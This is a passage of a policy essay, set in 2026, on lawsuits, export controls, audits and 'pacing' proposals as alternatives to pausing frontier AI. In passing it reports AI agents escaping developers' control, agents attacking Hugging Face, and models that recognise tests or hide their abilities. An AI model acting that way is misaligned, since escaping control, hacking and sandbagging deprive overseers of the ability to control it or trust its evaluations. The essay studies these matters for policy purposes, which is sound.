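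The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable future models and quick notice of serious ways around its safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). His department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

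The directive took effect far faster than any of the AI laws could have. It also restricted use inside Anthropic, whose foreign staff lost access. But it did not restrict training, and no court reviewed it before it ended.

### The lawsuits of 2026

Florida was the first state to ask a court to limit the development of new models. It had sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 28 September the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. In the motion, Uthmeier relies partly on OpenAI's public calls for a slowdown and says the company had asked the government to "tie them to the mast". OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that rules should apply to the whole industry.

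Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). By then eight other states had sued OpenAI. They want it barred from developing models that improve themselves unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values.

The nonprofits' lawsuit of 12 November goes further by naming Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies together. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), the plaintiffs want a judge to stop all of them from developing or deploying new AI models. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets a judge order a company to stop them. The practices they call unlawful include developing human-level AI, letting AI systems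 improve themselves, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), by Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, quotes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

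The nonprofits must first show that they have lost money or property, since the law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the nonprofits can probably meet this requirement.

Showing that developing advanced AI is unlawful or unfair will be harder. The executives' warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of the danger, but knowing of a danger does not make an activity illegal. No statute bans building human-level AI, and California's legislature could have restricted frontier development in SB 53 but required disclosure instead. The companies can argue that a judge should not impose a ban that legislators declined to pass. The nonprofits can answer that, under California case law, a practice may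 be unfair even if no statute forbids it. A judge might accept this for a specific practice, such as testing hacking agents without proper isolation, but freezing development at five companies would be an extraordinary use of a consumer protection law.

California's own lawsuit, filed four days later, is narrower and more likely to succeed. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which covers harm to a whole community, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were strictly controlled, while it removed safeguards from its models and missed signs that agents had escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more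 than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had made only 27 public.

The attorney general wants OpenAI to end the alleged practices, give up any profits from them, repair the nuisance and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its operating company. The total depends on how the judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents is one violation, the two would owe $400,000, or about eight minutes of OpenAI's revenue. If the judge counts each person the company misled, and there were a million, the limit would be $5 billion. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting individual marketing messages for a medical implant.

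An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than any money OpenAI had to pay. The order could require OpenAI to have isolated systems or constant monitoring in place before any hacking test, and OpenAI would be in contempt of court if it ignored it. It would apply before a model's release, when SB 53 mostly requires only paperwork.

The FTC is at an earlier stage. It confirmed in September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, for documents about safety incidents, and it later sought testimony from Anthropic executives. These demands are not accusations, and companies that receive them can keep training models. If the FTC finds deception, it could negotiate a settlement that includes outside audits or limits on testing.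 It seems unlikely to require a company to delete a model unless it can tie the model to unlawfully obtained data.

### How these halts differ from a pause

| | What stopped | Where | For how long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | One product | Italy | Four weeks | Notices, objection forms and an age check |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | One use of face recognition | One company's business | Five years | The order expires |
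| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Two versions of one model | Worldwide | Almost three weeks | A new filter and promises to the government |
| Pause letter's proposal, 2023 | All training above GPT-4's level | Every lab | At least six months | Shared safety protocols |

An enforcement order stops one company while its competitors carry on. Fable's customers could switch to another developer's model the same evening, so the order did little to slow the industry. Supporters of a pause want all developers to stop together, partly for this reason.

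Enforcement also normally requires a breach of the law. Export controls are unusual in not requiring one, and the government did not accuse Anthropic of a breach when it used them in June. A pause would stop even companies that have broken no law.

A halt ends once the company fixes the problem. The fixes in Italy and at Anthropic were quick because the authorities asked for things that engineers and lawyers already knew how to do. The eight states suing OpenAI are asking it to ensure that a self-improving model is aligned with human values, which nobody yet has a reliable way to do. If a judge imposed that condition and took it literally, the ban would be an open-ended pause on such models for OpenAI, lasting until researchers found a way to meet the condition.

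Existing law could also hinder a general pause. Bot Mutiny, citing CBS News, notes that another lawsuit alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development. A company could therefore be taken to court both for refusing to stop and for agreeing with its competitors to slow down.

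## Whether these measures can replace a pause

In 2026 the leaders of several AI companies said the industry had to slow down, and some politicians and researchers again called for a complete halt. Disclosure, existing law and audits can replace a pause only if they achieve what a pause is meant to achieve.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, separates three abilities that a society needs. Safety progress is the ability to build more capable AI safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous development is, and capability restraint is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Disclosure and audits improve risk evaluation, while a pause is a form of capability restraint. Better knowledge of a danger restrains a developer only if the developer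 chooses to act on it or someone else can force it to.

### How Amodei's position changed

Anthropic supported disclosure laws such as SB 53 in 2025. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency had been the right policy while the risks were vague, because a detailed law might have missed the real dangers. He thought that time had passed, mainly because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had shown how well AI could hack. He wanted the United States to regulate frontier models the way its aviation agency regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

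In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

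In September, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company to verify any slowdown, that companies in democracies agree on common limits with government support, and that the United States seek an agreement with China.

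He also argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so researchers could have learned little about those risks by studying them. This is a fair point about technical research, but the pause letter also called for time to set up auditors and regulators, work that did not depend on stronger models. Frontier AI still had no generally accepted audit criteria in January 2026, so the time would have been useful.

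On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation:

- Companies assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, test and audit frontier models.
- Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit" prevents AI from building its successors without human involvement.
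- A qualified agency paces the frontier by blocking models whose capabilities have outgrown their safeguards.

The speed limit would be a 60-to-90-day waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to develop the next one. The government could block training as well as release. Michael Parekh, a technology commentator, calls this close to "a license to train" in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026).

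| | June | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Amodei wanted to limit | Release of models that fail tests | The speed at which capabilities grow | Training, internal use and release of models without adequate safeguards |
| Who would act | The government, advised by outside testers | Companies together, with government support | A government agency following a set procedure |
| His view of stopping | Stricter measures might be needed later | Pacing does not mean halting training | A pause is "infeasible and undesirable" |

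In the November essay Amodei gave three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop building advanced AI if it no longer believed this could be done safely. Still, his position had changed considerably since June, when he wanted the government to be able to keep an unsafe product off the market. By November he wanted it to be able to prevent a company from training the model at all.

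### Calls for a halt

In August, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause or face action by the Senate, according to *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building* (Stanciuc, 2026). The next month, in *Pause AI Development NOW*, Sanders (2026) called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, which he defines as an artificial mind smarter than any human and able to operate beyond human control. He has since sponsored the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and in December he told the Senate that he would "rather be safe than sorry", as Giella reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

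Sanders relies heavily on the companies' own admissions that they cannot fully control their models. But his definition of superintelligence would be hard to enforce, because a developer does not know before training whether a model will be smarter than any human. A permanent ban also differs from a pause because it sets no condition for resuming work.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, replied to Amodei the day after his November essay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supported the first three principles but wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the Americans were serious. The two countries would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then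 as slowly as they could without losing.

Lifland and Amodei differ mostly about how long safety research will take. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", and hopes for an extra year or two. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably essential.

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, published a draft of such an agreement in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Countries would register every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, and inspectors would check how their owners used them. The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer, since better algorithms could make a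 small training run dangerous. People could keep using existing AI systems that are safe.

The draft agreement's limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so it would stop almost all frontier training. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would have worked technically if governments had adopted it at once, but they acknowledge that the political will did not exist. They also warn that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. This is a serious problem because Anthropic has trained leading models with less computing power, and the ban on research is much harder to verify than the limit on chips.

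### Objections to slowing down at all

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, rejected the premise. In August 2025 he argued that predictions of runaway self-improvement had proved wrong, because the leading companies' models still had similar abilities. In October he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was scaring legislators into passing rules that suited it.

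His first objection is weaker now. The leading companies are still close together, but METR's study found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. All the companies can speed up without any of them pulling ahead. The accusation about motives is harder to dismiss, since a company as rich as Anthropic can easily afford audits that a startup would struggle to pay for. But limits on the most capable models most restrict the companies that build them, including Anthropic.

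The best-known critics of the 2023 letter have not moved closer to supporting a pause in their later books and papers. In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treated warnings of doom and promises of abundance as two kinds of hype. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI would change society over decades, and that governments should make institutions more resilient instead of restricting who can build models. Both works appeared before the incidents of 2026, which are evidence that loss of control is not purely hypothetical.

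Dave Karpf, a longtime writer on technology executives, responded to Amodei's September essay with similar suspicion of the industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition is driving a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He does not want the industry to police itself. His objection applies equally to a slowdown that companies arrange among themselves and to disclosures they can stop and auditors they choose.

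### What a halt would cost and leave undone

Urs Gasser objected in 2023 that nobody could enforce a moratorium worldwide. This is still a serious objection, because a company can hide a training run more easily than a product it sells. But any limit on capability has the same problem, including the one Amodei proposes. Audits at the levels reached so far cannot rule out a hidden run, so they have this problem too when they are used to enforce a limit.

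A halt is in one way easier to verify than a slowdown, because any large training run an inspector finds in progress is a violation. If a rule permits safety research but limits work on capabilities, the inspector also has to establish what the run is for, and a company could label the same experiment as either.

Foreign competition is a better argument against a long pause by one country than against a short one. Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by several months. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. On these assumptions, the United States could probably pause for a few months without losing its lead, but not for several years unless China paused too. Disclosure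 requirements have a similar weakness, since a Chinese company that sells only in China can ignore laws in California and Illinois.

The lost benefits could be enormous. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, and that a pause delayed this by one year. The delay would cost 30 million lives. There are about 8.2 billion people alive, so the pause would save as many lives as it cost if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by

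30 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.4 percentage points

This counts only people alive now and ignores every other harm and benefit. Even so, it shows that people should accept a year's delay if they think it would reduce the danger by a whole percentage point, but not if they think it would achieve nothing. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that too much regulation does very little harm compared with too little. She also thinks a society that stopped AI would probably not keep it stopped for very long, because people would remember how valuable it could be.

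The estimate therefore depends on how people would use the pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sanders "Pause to do what?" and argued that a halt could increase the risk of an AI takeover, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks it would be a "blunder" to stop and then resume in a worse position (*Putting Pacing Into Practice*, 2026). This could happen if chips kept improving during the halt, so that the first training runs afterwards produced a sudden jump in capability. A pause would be safer if it also limited the growth of computing power and included a research programme. The 2023 letter included such a programme but no limit on chips.

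The 2023 critics were right that a pause would do nothing for people harmed by existing systems, while existing law can help them now. Governments would therefore still need to enforce the law during a pause, which they can do, but it does not follow that the law can replace a pause.

Disclosure has also produced evidence, as its defenders promised. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack was one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down, and Sanders quoted the agents' messages in his call for a halt. This supports the theory that legislators should begin with transparency and use what they learn. But it complicates the argument that transparency can substitute for slowing down, because the evidence led several well-informed people to conclude that companies should slow down.

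### What disclosure and audits would leave undone

A developer could publish everything the law requires, pass an honest audit every year and still train models as fast as its chips allowed. Audits therefore limit capability only if a bad result restricts the next training run.

These measures may also come too late, as an audit of OpenAI's finished products would have in the Hugging Face case. Embedded evaluators and Amodei's risk assessments at the start of training would help, but a prediction made before training is much less certain than a test of the finished model.

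In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) adds that a developer close to building a dangerous model already holds methods that a rival government could steal and use, even if the developer then stops. Westover compares waiting for a failed safety test to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver thinks.

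A harder problem is that an auditor may find a danger nobody can fix. An aircraft inspector who finds a cracked wing can order a new one, because engineers know how to build a sound wing. Westover argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Amodei disagrees and thinks careful training, inspection of models' internal workings and a willingness to hold models back can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the belief that "operational excellence" is enough, and thinks the approach works better for today's systems than for superintelligent ones.

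Neither side can prove its case about systems that do not exist yet. But audits can replace a pause only if Amodei's view is right, and a pause is useful if he might be wrong. OpenAI improved its monitoring within weeks of the attack, which is the sort of practical repair Amodei has in mind, but in the experiments, skilled auditors often missed the planted flaws.

Competition makes this harder. The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. At a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause by OpenAI and its competitors, but *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) notes that agreement could be hard to reach. An honest audit can also put a company at a disadvantage if it delays a model while a competitor with a lenient auditor releases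 one.

Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. He says candidates who chose Anthropic for its safety practices often prompted other companies to adopt them. This seems plausible for practices that require little sacrifice. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company might make that sacrifice once or twice, but probably not for several years. A mandatory audit removes much of the competitive disadvantage within one country, as a mandatory pause would.

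### How much time the milder measures buy

Anthropic has begun to try out the waiting period on itself. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Researchers have estimated how much delay this and other measures would cause:

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining, while research continues | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
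| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months (Lifland) |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement by AI | About a year (Larsen and Dean) |

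Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the delay would be short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei hoped that pacing would gain a year or two, which is much longer than 126 days.

These figures are less independent than they look, since Lifland, Larsen and Dean all write for the AI Futures Project and Gould and Bostock used its model. Lifland stresses that his figures are the middle of wide ranges. The comparison between measures is more reliable than any single figure, because an error in the model would probably shift all the figures in the same direction.

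*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes combining disclosure and audit with a limit on capabilities research. Each company would have to move computing power away from that research and regularly publish how it divides its computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In the paper's example, a company cuts the share for capabilities research from 64% to 19% and uses most of the freed computing power to serve customers. People would keep the benefits of current AI and might even get more of them, which partly answers the objection that a pause would take them away. Larsen and Dean do not think a year of this would be enough, and would use the year to negotiate something more durable.

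Amodei considered a cap like this in September, but by November he preferred blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. According to Parekh, Amodei prefers this because it rewards companies for making models safer. A cap slows careful and careless companies equally. But an auditor can count chips far more easily than judge whether a model is safe.

### A stop triggered by an audit

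These measures can be combined with a pause, so that development continues until an audit finds a specified danger and then stops until the developer has dealt with it. In one version, which Westover calls safety-case-based pacing, a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape control, and must halt development if it fails. OpenAI proposed something similar in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's November essay. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

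OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 was a rough private example of a pause triggered by a capability threshold. It was prompted partly by signs that the company's next model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided what to stop. In a public version, different people would do these three things.

The threshold must be set before anyone knows which model will cross it. Otherwise a company with billions of dollars invested in a finished model will find reasons to raise the threshold. It must also be precise. Anthropic and METR disagreed in November about an early warning threshold. If that threshold had required Anthropic to stop, they would have been arguing over whether the company could continue its main business.

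Because tests and decisions take time, the threshold also has to be well below the dangerous level. Suppose auditors test a model in training every two months and need one month to finish, and the agency takes another month to act. A model that crosses the threshold just after a test could improve for four more months before anyone stops it. If the tested ability doubles every four months, the model will by then be twice as capable as the threshold allows, so the threshold must be no higher than half the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every two months, the threshold must be no higher than a quarter of that level. Faster progress therefore requires an earlier stop or much more frequent tests, which is what Westover's warning about the cliff means in practice.

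The test must detect when a model crosses the threshold, even if the model recognises tests or hides its abilities. Auditors can measure hidden abilities fairly well if they are allowed to retrain the model. They are much worse at working out what a model would try to do outside a test, so a trigger based on ability is more practical than one based on intentions. Companies would also have a reason to avoid tests that might produce a bad result, so someone else has to choose the tests and when to run them.

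No test will settle every case, so the law must say who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear, and that choice determines how much of a pause results. Training will usually continue if an auditor must prove that a model is dangerous, and the audit may make a risky project look approved. If the developer must instead prove that the model is safe, training will usually stop. This second rule would amount to a pause at the threshold for every company it covers if Westover is right that nobody can yet prove a sufficiently capable model safe. Westover also lists the risk that such a rule could stop development for too long while an adversary caught up.

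Someone also needs the power to act on the result, which METR lacks. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 showed that a government can move quickly, but also that a company may dispute an unexplained order. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power to block training and deployment but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is immature. A workable law could let an agency order a short stop immediately, require the agency to publish its reasons as far as security allows, and give the company a quick appeal to a court.

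A legal power to order a stop would also help companies that want to slow down together. Amodei noted in September that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult, as the lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow down illustrates. Companies that stop on a public authority's order are in a much safer legal position than companies that agree among themselves to stop.
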